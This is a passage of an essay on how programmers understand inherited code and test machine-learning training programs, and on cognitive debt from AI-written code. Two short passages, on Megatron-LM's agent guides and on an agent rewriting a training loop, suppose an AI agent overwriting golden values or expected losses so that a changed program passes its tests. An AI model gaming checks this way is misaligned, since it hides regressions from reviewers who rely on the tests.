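His main evidence concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. Group A had written a good compiler for one programming language. Group B had to write one for a slightly extended version of that language on a different computer, and decided to build on group A's work. Under a contract, group A supplied the annotated program, much written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

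Group B designed the extensions and sent its proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, group B did not use facilities that the compiler already had and instead proposed patches that would have ruined its simple structure. The members of group A saw this at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Group B finished its compiler, and other programmers then took it over without group A's help. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but that shapeless additions had made it useless.

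This is an anecdote, with no measurements and no second project for comparison. Group B may have read carelessly or known less about compilers. However, Naur reports that the documentation discussed the neglected facilities at length, so missing documentation wasn't the problem. Group B's patches might have passed any test of the compiler's output. Naur notes that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all produce the right behaviour, and he thought only someone with the theory could tell which ones suited the design.

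His second case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years, and relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code. Other groups ran particular installations with full documentation and guidance, but regularly ran into problems that the first group could easily solve. This is weaker evidence, because years of full-time practice would give anyone an advantage, whether or not a document could have conveyed the same knowledge.

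### Whether a new team can rebuild the theory

Naur wrote that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program goes on running for years. To revive it, a new team has to rebuild the theory, which he called "strictly impossible" to do from the documentation alone. He argued that to change a program well, a programmer has to notice how new demands resemble old ones. People can't state criteria for such similarities, just as they can't for similarities between faces or tunes. A document contains only what somebody managed to state, so it can't contain the theory.

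One objection is that people do learn to change code whose authors have gone. In decomposition.al's *Refactoring as a way to understand code* (2015), a researcher who often has to modify undocumented, untested research code says they learn little by reading it, so they restructure it instead.

The argument also has a gap, because a person can learn to recognize a tune from a recording even if nobody can state how to recognize it. Newton's mechanics is one of Naur's own examples of a theory. Students must be able to apply it to pendulums as well as planets, and they learn to do so largely from books and exercises, some three centuries after Newton died.

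Naur could answer that the students also have teachers, and that someone has had Newton's theory ever since Newton devised it. He could add that the researcher has more than documentation to work from, since anyone who restructures a program can also run it and may know similar programs. He already conceded in his paper that a new team would nearly always have some knowledge of the original theory, and said that revival is costly at best and may produce a theory that differs from the original and conflicts with the program text.

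With these qualifications the claim is much easier to accept, but it no longer rules out much. The strict version applies only to people who have nothing but documents, and maintainers can usually run the program too. The remaining warning is that the work is slow and the new theory may be false. The lender's new programmer might decide that the 30-day branch keeps a promise to customers, and make other changes on that assumption for years.

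Naur preferred to let the new team discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh, which he expected to take no more work than revival. The SICPers post *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* objects that starting from scratch makes it easy to lose the lessons of the old system. If a team rewrote the lender's program from the written policy of 2 per cent per full week, it would leave out the branch, and customers would start paying twice on day 30. Barn and Clark, who reappraised Naur's paper in 2011, instead want to base software design on the idea of a theory, and think this calls for new tools.

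### The owner of a complete table

Someone could have a complete table of the fees that `late_fee` returns without ever having seen its code. For balances up to £10,000, counted in pence, and delays of up to a year, the table would have about 366 million rows.

The owner can say what the program would do if an input changed, and can explain individual fees in Woodward's sense. A customer who owed £200 paid nothing because she was exactly 30 days late, and she would have paid £16 if she had been 29 or 31 days late. So the owner understands why customers pay what they pay, but not yet why the program is as it is. This gap becomes clear when something other than the input changes.

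Take a changed line. The lender wants to raise the rate to 3 per cent, and a programmer replaces the first `0.02` in the function with `0.03`. In the version we have seen, every fee except the one on day 30 goes up by half. But the function might have looked like this, perhaps because the lender once charged a different rate after four weeks:

```
def late_fee(balance, days):
    if days == 30:
        return 0
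    if days < 28:
        return balance * 0.02 * (days // 7)
    return balance * 0.02 * (days // 7)
```

Now the same edit raises only the fees for the first four weeks. The two versions have identical tables before the edit and different ones after it, so the owner can't work out the effect of the edit from the table. Woodward makes a similar point about statistics. Falling air pressure causes storms and also moves the barometer, but a list of which quantities are statistically relevant to which would fit several other causal structures. An owner with the source code and a computer can avoid the problem by making the edit and generating a new table.

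The source code helps less when a requirement changes. Suppose the lender launches a second kind of loan, which a different program bills, and wants to charge late fees on it. Should customers with the new loan pay nothing on day 30? If the branch prevents a double charge by the old billing run, the new loan doesn't need it. If the branch keeps a promise to all customers, the new loan does. The code and all 366 million rows of the table are the same in both cases, so the owner can use them to find out what the program does but not what it should do.

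Finally, suppose the billing department replaces its program with one that adds no late fee. `late_fee` still returns 0 on day 30 and every row of the table is still accurate, but these customers now escape the fee. A larger table that also covered the billing program could have caught this. But nobody can list in advance everything outside a program that might change, and Naur pointed out that only someone who already understands the world around the program can decide which parts of it are relevant. In a talk at the software conference Deconstruct, Belshee described a version of this problem inside large programs, where a programmer correctly understands some code in one context, then changes it and breaks a distant part that uses the same code for another purpose.

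Debian's faulty random number generator shows that even a complete table of inputs and outputs may not be enough to reveal a fault it records. Rows that differed only in the unpredictable data a program supplied to the generator would have had the same output. The owner would have needed a reason to compare those rows, and would have had to know what the data was for to see that the identical outputs were disastrous.

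### What each practice can answer

The four questions also separate the practices that programmers use on old code.

| Practice | Changed input | Changed line | Changed requirement | Changed environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Characterization test | Yes, for inputs tried | Only after someone makes the edit | No | Only if someone reruns it there |
| Mutant | No | Yes, for that edit and the outputs checked | No | No |
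| Trial removal | No | Yes, for a deletion, if someone notices the harm | Sometimes, through complaints | Only for conditions during the trial |
| Written reason | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, if it covers the case | Yes, if it mentions what changed |
| Theory in Naur's sense | Roughly | Usually | Yes | Yes, if its holder hears of the change |

A written reason helps only if it is true and its author foresaw what later readers would need. The comment about the billing run is a warning to anyone who replaces that program, but it leaves out whether customers ever learned of the exemption and came to count on it. Someone with the theory might know, or know whom to ask. But they can misremember, so even they should run the program to find the fee at 31 days.

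### Tests and throwaway changes as ways to learn

A programmer can answer only a narrow question with one mutant, but can learn a lot from a series of them. Each mutant is a small intervention in Woodward's sense. Changing 30 to 29 in the branch moves the free day and leaves the other fees unchanged, so the programmer learns exactly which fees depend on that number. This works only if the programmer changes one thing at a time. Feathers thought the key to working with legacy code was being able to know that you are doing this, and he relied on tests for that.

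A mutant that changes no test result is harder to interpret. The one that replaced `balance` with 200 survived the first four tests, although the fee depends on the balance. Redundant code can also mislead. Suppose the lender's web page and its database both reject negative payments. Removing either check alone has no effect, so a programmer who tries them one by one may conclude that neither matters and delete both. Woodward's account also allows combined changes, and removing both checks together would show that the rejection of negative payments depends on them.

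Experiments of this kind show what depends on the code, but seldom what the code depends on, such as the billing run. They can still suggest where to ask. A programmer who learns that the branch affects only day 30 can ask the billing department a much better question than "what does this function do?"

Feathers recommends writing characterization tests partly for what the programmer learns by writing them. The programmer has to find out how to run the code, which inputs to try and which results are surprising. Stemmler's *How to Improve Legacy Code w/ Characterization Tests* describes the tests as merely documenting what code already does, which is true once they are finished. Someone who inherits 400 finished tests gets the results without the practice of finding them. Accordingly, Qualilogy's *Legacy application* says the tests should give a new team some knowledge of a program, but doesn't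 promise a full transfer.

Qualilogy applies the idea to a 2,063-line function in an early version of Microsoft Word. It doesn't try to understand the first 200 lines, which are mostly obscure variables. A later section sets the font type when Word saves a document in another format, and Qualilogy plans a test for each type in the code and one for a type that doesn't exist. Another part, which keeps track of bookmarks, looks too complex to test without help. Certain blocks of code also recur before each section, and Qualilogy plans to check the documentation or ask the current team about them.

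Programmers can also draw what they learn. Sherman (2013), in notes on Feathers's book, describes effect sketches, in which bubbles stand for things that can change and arrows lead to whatever changes as a result. Feathers uses them to decide where to put tests. The sketches show what depends on what, and Woodward counts diagrams among the ways to convey an explanation.

For code too tangled to sketch, Feathers suggests scratch refactoring. The programmer restructures the code without tests, moving pieces and renaming things until its workings become clearer, then keeps the notes and throws the new code away. Mistakes can't harm users, because nobody else runs the new code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the more general idea that people may come to grasp how things depend on one another by handling them, before they can represent those dependencies in their minds.

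BookForge's *Scratch refactoring for code understanding*, a guide derived from the book, lists two risks. A programmer may grow attached to the new structure and impose it on the real code later, or may make a mistake while restructuring and so misunderstand how the program works. Characterization tests help with the second risk, because a programmer who thinks they now understand the function can predict its result for an input they haven't tried, then run the original code to check.

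## Recording the behaviour of machine-learning code

A programmer who thinks they understand `late_fee` can predict the fee for a new delay and check the prediction in a second. A training program, by contrast, may give a different result each time it runs, even if nobody has changed it. An engineer who inherits one might record that the finished model recognizes 91.3 per cent of a set of photographs, but they can't check later changes by looking for that exact number, because the unchanged program might give 90.8 or 91.6 per cent on the next run.

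Part of the variation comes from the random seed, and part from the hardware. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A GPU, the kind of chip used to train most large models, divides a long sum among thousands of small processors, and another type of GPU may divide it differently. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so these differences can grow.

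The engineer also can't look up the correct result. The lender's policy states the right fee, but nobody knows beforehand what accuracy a model should reach. An accuracy of 88 per cent could be due to a fault in the code, an unlucky random seed or difficult photographs.

Many faults in training programs are also silent errors, which raise no error message and leave the usual measurements looking normal. They are possible because the update step keeps lowering the loss with whatever still works. For example, the code that prepared inputs for the Pixtral model returned only the first item of each batch, so the program went on learning without much of its data. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, collected 88 silent errors with known causes. Users' own code and the training frameworks each accounted for 32 per cent, and most of the rest came from mathematical routines,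 hardware and compilers.

A full training run can be too expensive to repeat just to check a refactoring. Training BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, took three and a half months on 384 GPUs. Engineers therefore test with short runs of small models, which can miss faults that appear only at full size or late in training.

### Identical bits

The strictest test requires the new version to produce the same parameters as the old one, down to the last bit. The engineer fixes every random seed, uses the same machine and library versions, turns on the slower operations that always add numbers in the same order, and trains for perhaps ten steps. The test then computes a hash of all the parameters and compares it with the hash stored from the old version.

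Comparing fingerprints suits changes that shouldn't affect the arithmetic, such as renaming variables or moving a function to another file. If the engineer accidentally drops a term from the loss, the fingerprint will almost certainly change. If the fingerprints match, that is very good evidence that both versions did the same thing in the ten steps tested. The test doesn't cover code that first runs at step 1,000, such as code that lowers the learning rate or saves a copy of the model.

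The test also fails after many harmless changes. If the new version draws one extra random number before it shuffles the data, every later step will differ, as in the prize draw. Most changes that speed up training also reorder arithmetic, so an engineer who insisted on bit-identical results would have to reject them.

### Numbers within a tolerance

A looser test passes if no number differs by more than a chosen tolerance. The engineer feeds the same batch to both versions and compares the tensors, which are the arrays of numbers that pass through the model, and the gradient, which is the list of slopes for all the parameters.

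A tolerance well below the rounding noise causes constant false alarms, and one well above it hides real faults. The choice is difficult for large models because they often train in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Engineers testing such code often have to allow differences of 0.01 or more. *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a post on the forum for the machine-learning library PyTorch, reports first-step losses of 4.0953 and 4.0978 from two settings that should have agreed. A tolerance of 0.01 would have hidden this difference, whatever its cause.

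Rounding errors tend to fall in both directions and partly cancel, while a fault may push the model the same way at every step. A difference of 0.0024 can therefore matter even when rounding noise is larger. The engineer can run the comparison in 64-bit numbers, which keep about 16 digits. The rounding noise then almost disappears but the fault stays about the same size, so the engineer can set a tolerance of, say, 0.0000001. But code written for speed on a particular GPU often runs in only one number format.

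### Stored loss curves

Engineers can also record the loss at each step of a short training run and compare later runs with that record. The record is a golden master of the training process, and it covers the data loading, the model and the update step together. A tensor test of the model alone wouldn't reveal that the program had started reading the same examples twice.

NVIDIA records the behaviour of Megatron-LM, its library for training large language models. Petrakian's *Testing Guide* explains that each functional test runs a training script and has files of "golden values", stored separately for each software environment and hardware platform. The guide's example test uses eight GPUs, five repeats and a time limit of 1,800 seconds. A companion guide, reproduced in the directory SkillsMP, says to run these tests whenever a change could plausibly shift loss curves.

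A loss curve summarizes a very large calculation, and many faults barely affect it in the first hundred steps. Deliberate changes to the code alter the curve, so someone has to decide each time whether the new one is acceptable.

Both guides are instructions for AI coding agents and show how one company directs its agents. There seems to be little published research so far on testing the training code that agents write. Petrakian's table of common problems attributes a golden-value mismatch after a code change to "Numerical regression" and gives the fix as downloading new golden values after a clean run. An agent that followed this literally would make the regression the new standard. The phrase "after a clean run" may imply that someone has already judged the change acceptable, but the table doesn't specify who should judge it or how.

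SkillsMP also lists an agent procedure that replaces golden values, scores how far they moved, and writes a summary for the proposed change. The score and summary are more useful to a reviewer than a silently replaced file. However, a small score doesn't show that a change is harmless, as the two losses on the PyTorch forum suggest.

Recording the values can itself expose faults. shanmugamr (2026) added 25 tests to the part of Megatron-LM that runs finished models, and logged 12 issues in the process. Another test had to be removed because the program returned "not a number" for some results, which the testing tool couldn't compare. The underlying fault was understandably outside the scope of the work, but a test marked as suspicious would have kept a record of it beside the code.

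### Comparing many runs

Suppose an engineer changes how the program shuffles the training examples. Every run then processes the data in a different order, so the bits, the tensors and the step-by-step losses all change, even if the program is as good as before. The engineer can only test whether the new version trains equally good models on average.

Failing to find a significant difference between two versions of the code does not show that they are equal, especially after only a few training runs. Suppose the new version is really worse by one standard deviation of the seed noise, the variation in results between random seeds. With three runs of each version and a 5 per cent significance level, a standard test would miss this about 77 per cent of the time. With fewer runs it would miss the difference even more often, so an engineer who tests less is more likely to conclude that the versions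 are equal.

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test assumes that the two versions differ meaningfully until the results show otherwise. The engineer chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and accepts the new version only if the results rule out a difference that large in either direction. To check this, they calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two versions' averages and see whether all of it lies within the margin. A version that differs by the full margin then has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing.

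Let *d* be the margin measured in standard deviations of seed noise. If the two versions are truly equal on average and the engineer wants an 80 per cent chance of showing it, each version needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / *d*² ≈ 17.1 / *d*²

runs. The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent limit on wrongly accepting a version, and the 1.282 from the 80 per cent chance of accepting an equal one. The 2 is there because both averages are uncertain.

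| Margin, in standard deviations | Runs of each version | Total runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 18 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 138 |
| 0.25 | 275 | 550 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and each run takes one GPU-day, showing agreement within 0.15 points takes 138 GPU-days. With three runs of each version, the confidence interval extends 1.34 standard deviations either side of the measured difference, so it can't fit within a margin of one standard deviation, whatever the results. These figures use a normal approximation and assume the noise is known. Estimating the noise from the same runs requires a few more runs, and a small real difference between the versions would require more still.

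MLPerf, a set of benchmarks on which companies compete to train models quickly, shows how many runs people do in practice. Competitors train a model until it reaches a fixed quality, and the organizers compare the amount of training it needed with "reference convergence points" recorded from a reference program. MLCommons' *Contributing*, which sets out the rules for reference programs, usually requires 10 runs from competitors, but only 3 for the largest language model, Llama 3.1 405B, because each run is expensive. The reference program must run with at least twice as many seeds, at three or more batch sizes. For most benchmarks in the rules, the standard deviation between seeds in the amount of training needed is 3 to 10 per cent of the average.

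Comparing 10 runs with 20 by the method above can show that two programs agree to within about 1.1 standard deviations. For the language model BERT at its smallest batch size, the standard deviation is 9 per cent, so two programs could pass this test and still differ by up to 10 per cent in the amount of training they need.

MLPerf's check, however, is meant to catch entries that converge faster than the reference, according to Dell Technologies' *MLPerf Training introduction*. It is not an equivalence test. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* says that the organizers adjusted results that needed fewer passes through the data than the reference did. This suits a competition, because a competitor whose model learns suspiciously quickly may have altered the task. A maintainer is usually more worried about a fault that makes the model learn more slowly, which in MLPerf only gives the team a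 worse time.

Comparing many runs of the old and new versions can reveal any change that affects the chosen score, even one that nobody thought to test for. It can't reveal a fault that both versions share, and it gives little help in finding the cause of a difference in score.

### The layers that drifted apart in BLOOM

The training of BLOOM at Hugging Face in 2022 had a fault that would have been very hard to see in a loss curve. The model was too large for one GPU, so the program split most of its layers among several. Each GPU got a full copy of some small layers called LayerNorm, and all the GPUs had to update these copies in the same way to keep them identical.

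The program used an update routine from the DeepSpeed library that included gradient clipping, a safeguard that scales down unusually large gradients. Because of a bug, the routine clipped the gradients for the unsplit layers only on the first GPU. Whenever clipping took effect, that GPU changed its copy of those layers less than the other GPUs changed theirs, so the copies drifted apart.

No error message appeared, and the loss and accuracy looked normal. The engineers might not have noticed the fault until they merged the pieces of the model into one file. Jiang and colleagues report that they found it by luck after 10 days, while investigating something else. Merging the copies and limiting the damage took nine more days, though the paper elsewhere gives 12 days for diagnosis and repair.

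To measure the harm, Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model. After 4,000 steps, merging the copies raised the loss by about 3 per cent on one set of held-out text and by nearly 5 per cent on another. Both increases were larger than at 2,000 steps.

### Rules learned from healthy runs

Checking that all copies of an unsplit layer were equal would have exposed the fault at once. The copies must be equal at every step, whatever the seed, even though their values keep changing. Programmers call such a rule an invariant. TrainCheck, a tool that Jiang and colleagues built after studying the BLOOM case, learns invariants from programs that appear to work and checks them while another program trains.

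TrainCheck first records a healthy run, logging which library functions the program calls, in what order and with what inputs, and how the model changes. It stores fingerprints of tensors instead of their full contents. It also logs the context of each event, such as the step number and the GPU.

It then looks for rules that fit one of five templates. In the first, two values stay equal. In the second, one event happens during another, such as the parameters changing during the update step. In the third, certain calls occur in a fixed order, such as clearing the old gradients before computing new ones. The other two concern the inputs and outputs of functions.

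For BLOOM, the first template produces a candidate rule that parameters should be equal across GPUs. In the healthy run, 38 pairs broke this rule for every one that satisfied it, because most layers were split. A tool that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. TrainCheck looks for a condition that separates the pairs that satisfy a rule from those that break it, and discards the rule only if it can't find one. Here, the equal pairs came from different GPUs and had a label marking the layer as not split, so TrainCheck adds this condition to the rule.

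TrainCheck needed only two GPUs to learn the rule that applied to BLOOM's 384. In a small reproduction of the fault, clipping first took effect in the second step, and TrainCheck reported the mismatch in the third. A difference of 0.00000001 in one value would have been enough to trigger the warning. The warning concerned only the unsplit layers, so it also helped narrow down the cause.

Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors they had reproduced. It caught 18, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitored loss and accuracy caught two between them, and a tool that checked tensor shapes caught one. TrainCheck's reports identified the exact cause in 10 cases and came close in the other eight. The two errors it missed were in a program that stopped too early because it miscalculated the number of steps and another that saved a corrupted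 copy of the model. Those faults lay in ordinary numbers and temporary variables, which TrainCheck doesn't track.

The rules scored an impressive 90 per cent with example programs that were well chosen, since they came from the same libraries as the faults. When Jiang and colleagues picked five tutorial programs at random from the relevant libraries, the rules caught on average 76 per cent of the 18 faults. One missed fault was in a rarely used kind of model that only one of the 15 available tutorials trained.

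TrainCheck also helped find six previously unknown bugs. Users had already reported the symptoms publicly, but nobody had identified the causes. In one case, a model had stopped learning after its owner adapted the program to run on several GPUs. The library had replaced the model's parameters with new ones, but the update step still referred to the old ones, so the new ones were never updated. By the time the paper appeared, developers had fixed three of the six bugs.

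Jiang and colleagues measured false alarms on 63 programs with no known bugs. The false-positive rate stayed below 2 per cent with rules from five or six example programs, and below 5 per cent with rules from two or three. However, six programs can produce about 3,000 rules, and 2 per cent of those would be 60 false alarms, so Jiang and colleagues kept only the 100 rules that seemed most useful. Of the 100 warnings for the model that had stopped learning, 48 were irrelevant. Many of these were about the program never using a function called ReLU, which the example program used but this model didn't need. Someone who knew the model could dismiss them quickly, but a newcomer might not be able to.

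Checking the rules typically slowed realistic training by less than 2 per cent, so an engineer can leave the checks on throughout an expensive job. The rules don't catch gradual numerical problems, because a fingerprint shows that two tensors differ but not by how much. If the example programs contain a fault, TrainCheck can learn it as a rule.

### Proving that two programs agree

An engineer can avoid differences caused by rounding and random seeds by comparing formulas instead of results. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes a simple description of a model, written as if for a single machine, and the plan for running it on many GPUs, then tries to prove that the two give the same output for every possible input.

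Suppose the simple description computes *ab* + *cd*, and the plan has one GPU compute *ab* and another compute *cd* before they add their results. If the plan leaves out the addition, the first GPU will continue with only *ab*. A numerical test with *c* = 0 would miss this error, and a low-precision test could miss it whenever *cd* was small. TrainVerify compares the formulas symbolically, so it detects that *ab* differs from *ab* + *cd*.

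Lu and colleagues counted 79 bugs caused by dividing up the work in three training systems, Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and nnScaler. Engineers can't easily expose such bugs by comparing results, because reordering the operations also changes the results and no single machine could run the full model for comparison. TrainVerify avoids the size problem by proving stage by stage that the divided computation is equivalent to the original, using smaller tensors whose results provably extend to the full size. It verified plans for Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, taking up to half a day for the largest models.

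This is a much stronger result than any number of passing runs, but it covers only the plan. The compilers, the arithmetic libraries, the communication software and the GPUs can still introduce errors. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover harmful rounding. And it assumes that the simple description is correct, so if that description contains the wrong loss formula, TrainVerify will verify a plan that implements the wrong formula.

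### A wrong average in widely used libraries

In October 2024, developers learned that several popular training libraries had been calculating the loss incorrectly under a common setting called gradient accumulation. Programmers use it when a batch of examples doesn't fit in a GPU's memory. The program processes the batch in smaller pieces, adds up the gradients and updates the parameters once. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* gives an example that uses four pieces of 8 examples in place of a batch of 32. The setting is supposed to save memory without changing the result.

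A language model's loss is an average over the tokens (words or parts of words) it has to predict. The libraries averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those results, which is correct only in special cases. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), by the maintainers of the affected Transformers library, says that the program should add up the loss over all the pieces and divide once by the total number of tokens, excluding the padding added to short texts.

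| Tokens in each piece | Average loss of each piece | Average of the averages | Average over all tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 90 | 2.0 and 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 50 and 50 | 2.0 and 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 and 90 | 1.0 and 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

In the first row, the correct calculation is (10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.1. The faulty calculation gives the two pieces equal weight, so each token in the short piece counts nine times as much as one in the long piece. When the pieces are the same length, both calculations give the same result.

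Daniel and Michael (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, a report from the software company Unsloth, say that one researcher noticed the fault in 2021 and another rediscovered it in October 2024. Many people had blamed rounding, but a more precise number format made no difference. When Daniel and Michael removed only the division from the loss, the curves for all the settings coincided, which showed that the discrepancy depended on the division. They also offer a proof that the faulty loss is always too high, but it assumes that long and short texts have the same average total loss. The last row of the table is a counterexample to the general claim.

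Hugging Face reports that it shipped a fix in less than 24 hours. In *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*, muellerzr (2024), a member of the team, found that the faulty curve was close to the correct one but not the same, and that the corrected losses agreed to about five decimal places. The same fault arose when several GPUs each averaged their own share of the data, because none of them had the total number of tokens. Further trouble may have followed, as a user of a version released after the fix reported a much larger loss with accumulation than without it in *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer*.

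One commenter in an online discussion of *Bugs in LLM Training* called the old behaviour a feature because it gave every example equal weight, instead of every token. Models can be trained that way, but the faulty code did so only when each piece of the batch contained a single example. Otherwise it gave each piece equal weight, and programmers usually choose the size of the pieces to suit the GPU's memory. An engineer who enlarged the pieces to suit a larger GPU could change what the model learned without meaning to.

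A characterization test written for the loss before anyone noticed the fault would not have revealed it. With pieces of 10 and 90 tokens, the test would have recorded the faulty value of 1.5 as correct, then failed when somebody corrected the code to give 1.1. With 50 tokens in each piece, it would have recorded 1.5 and passed both before and after the correction. Stored loss curves have the same weakness. TrainCheck would probably have missed the fault too, since the fault was in the library that its example programs used and changed none of the relationships it checks. TrainVerify would have caught it only if the simple description had used the right average.

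A better test processes the same texts once as a whole batch and once in uneven pieces, and checks that the losses agree. The engineer doesn't need to know that 1.1 is the right answer, only that the size of the pieces shouldn't matter. MLCommons already asks developers of newer reference programs to run basic experiments showing that gradient accumulation closely imitates training on large batches. But muellerzr's faulty curve could pass as a close imitation, and somebody has to know that accumulation exists only to save memory. An engineer who thought it was a setting that affects learning, like the learning rate, would expect the losses to differ.

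Suppose an AI agent rewrites the training program to make it faster, and the recorded loss changes from 1.5 to 1.1. The agent may have corrected an old fault or introduced a new one that happens to lower the loss. The test fails in the same way in both cases, so the agent could bring back the old fault by restoring the previous loss, or accept a new one by recording 1.1 as the expected loss. To choose correctly, the agent or its reviewer has to know what the average is for.

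## What happens when people work on code an AI wrote

A reviewer who asked an agent to write the training program and then watched it run may never have thought about how to average the loss, a decision they would have had to make if they had written the program by hand. This gap in understanding is called cognitive debt, though some researchers apply the term to one person's understanding and others to a team's.

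### One person's debt and a team's debt

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) treats cognitive debt as the gap between what a person or team understands and what their present or future work requires, so the size of the debt depends on the work. A programmer who doesn't understand `late_fee` can reword the lender's letters but can't safely replace the billing program.

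*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) applies the idea of cognitive debt to individuals. It says a person has cognitive debt if they don't understand a program well enough for a particular task. Other researchers use the term for a decline in mental effort or skill. The paper cites an experiment by Kosmyna and others in which 54 people wrote essays, and those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity in recordings of their brain activity. That finding about essay writers gives little reason to expect that a programmer will misunderstand a particular program.

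Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, uses "cognitive debt" to mean the erosion of a team's shared understanding of a system over time. She doesn't expect any one member to understand everything. Suppose Ana knows why the late fee is zero on day 30, and Ben knows how the letters go out. Each has a large gap in their knowledge, but the team can manage as long as they know whom to ask. If Ana leaves, the team's debt grows even though Ben knows as much as he did before.

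In November, Storey (2026) defined the debt in *Cognitive Tours* as the "absence or erosion" of shared understanding. The word "absence" matters for AI-written code because there may never have been any shared understanding to erode.

Storey separates cognitive debt from two other kinds:

- Technical debt is in the code. If the lender's programmers copied the fee calculation into two branches, they have to remember to change both.
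- Cognitive debt is in people. Nobody at the lender can predict what will happen on day 30 if the billing run moves.
- Intent debt is in documents and other records, or rather in what they leave out. The lender has no note explaining that the branch prevents a double charge.

She argues that each kind can cause the others. Newcomers can't form an accurate picture of a program whose purpose nobody recorded, and people who misunderstand a program tend to make it messier. Her example is a student team in a course she taught. In week eight, simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions. This is a teacher's diagnosis of a single team, and she acknowledges that the code may also have been messy.

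Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, is "a bit bemused" by the number of debt metaphors but finds this division sensible. The division is useful here because the kinds of debt need different remedies. An AI can reduce technical debt by tidying code while the team's understanding gets worse. Storey also recommends tests that capture the purpose of code as well as its behaviour. A characterization test such as `assert late_fee(200, 30) == 0` captures only behaviour, so even a thousand of them would not reduce the lender's intent debt.

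### Finding faults in familiar and unfamiliar code

Oertel and colleagues measured how well people understand code they have just produced with a language model. They analysed results from 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. In their crossover design, every participant worked under all the conditions, which reduced the effect of differences in skill.

The experiment used three short Java methods. One removes the final line break from a text, one converts percentages to grades, and one calculates invoices. Each participant wrote one method unaided, produced another with Qwen3-32B, a chat model that the researchers ran on their own hardware, and only read a description of the third. The researchers varied which method each participant wrote, generated or read about. They ran hidden tests on the finished methods and sent back any that failed, so both the self-written and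 the generated code passed before the next stage.

The participants then had to find faults in the code by reading it, without running it or looking anything up. They had not expected this, because the researchers had told them that the study was about code quality and efficiency. An experimenter planted four faults, such as a plus changed to a minus, in each method the participant had produced. The prepared version of the third method had five, so that participants could not assume that every method had four.

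| | Self-written | Generated with the model | Unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Wrong markings | 3 of 127 | 4 of 116 | 17 of 134 |
| Average time on the task | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per fault found, adjusted | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

Participants checked self-written code 20 per cent faster than generated code and found 11 per cent more of the faults. Oertel and colleagues tested for significance on a combined measure, the seconds per fault found. After adjusting for the task, its order and the participant's skill and experience, they found that self-written code took 21.7 per cent less time per fault (*p* = 0.043). The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 1 to 38 per cent, so the real difference could be trivial or substantial.

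The gap between generated and unseen code is much clearer. Participants needed 52 per cent less time per fault in code they had generated than in unseen code, with an interval of about 40 to 62 per cent. They had evidently learned a good deal while prompting the model, judging its answers and fitting them together, though some of that learning may have come from spending a quarter of an hour on the problem.

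Part of the advantage of self-written code came from memory. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59 per cent of the faults they found in self-written methods, and for 34 per cent of those they found in generated ones. They took the test in the same session, so the advantage may shrink after six months on another project.

Participants also produced a method faster with the model, in about 14 and a half minutes rather than nearly 25. They then spent only 30 seconds longer looking for faults, but they missed more of them. Ten participants admitted to checking generated code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Screen recordings showed no obvious sign that participants used the saved time to check the code more thoroughly.

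A programmer could have found many of the planted faults by running good characterization tests. The experiment therefore measures an ability that matters most where tests cover little of the code. It also measures whether people notice that code doesn't match a description, which is different from knowing why somebody wanted the behaviour described.

### Heavy reliance on the model

In an unplanned analysis, Oertel and colleagues measured what share of the lines in the finished method came from the model and how much of the task description each participant had copied into the prompts. Participants with higher values on either measure spent more time per fault, and those with high values on both spent even more than the two separate effects would suggest. People who rated themselves as more skilled with language models were also slower.

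These results come from 35 people who chose for themselves how to use the model. Weaker programmers may have copied more, and perhaps they would have been slow anyway. In the planned analysis, an extra point of self-rated coding skill, on a five-point scale, was associated with 37 per cent less time per fault. That difference was bigger than the one between self-written and generated code.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides somewhat better evidence from a randomized trial. The researchers asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on debugging, reading code and the library's concepts, without using AI.

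The group with AI scored 17 per cent lower on the quiz (*p* = 0.010), a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. They didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some spent more than 30 per cent of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them alone. Five participants in Oertel and colleagues' study similarly said that their own earlier mistakes had shown them where to look for faults.

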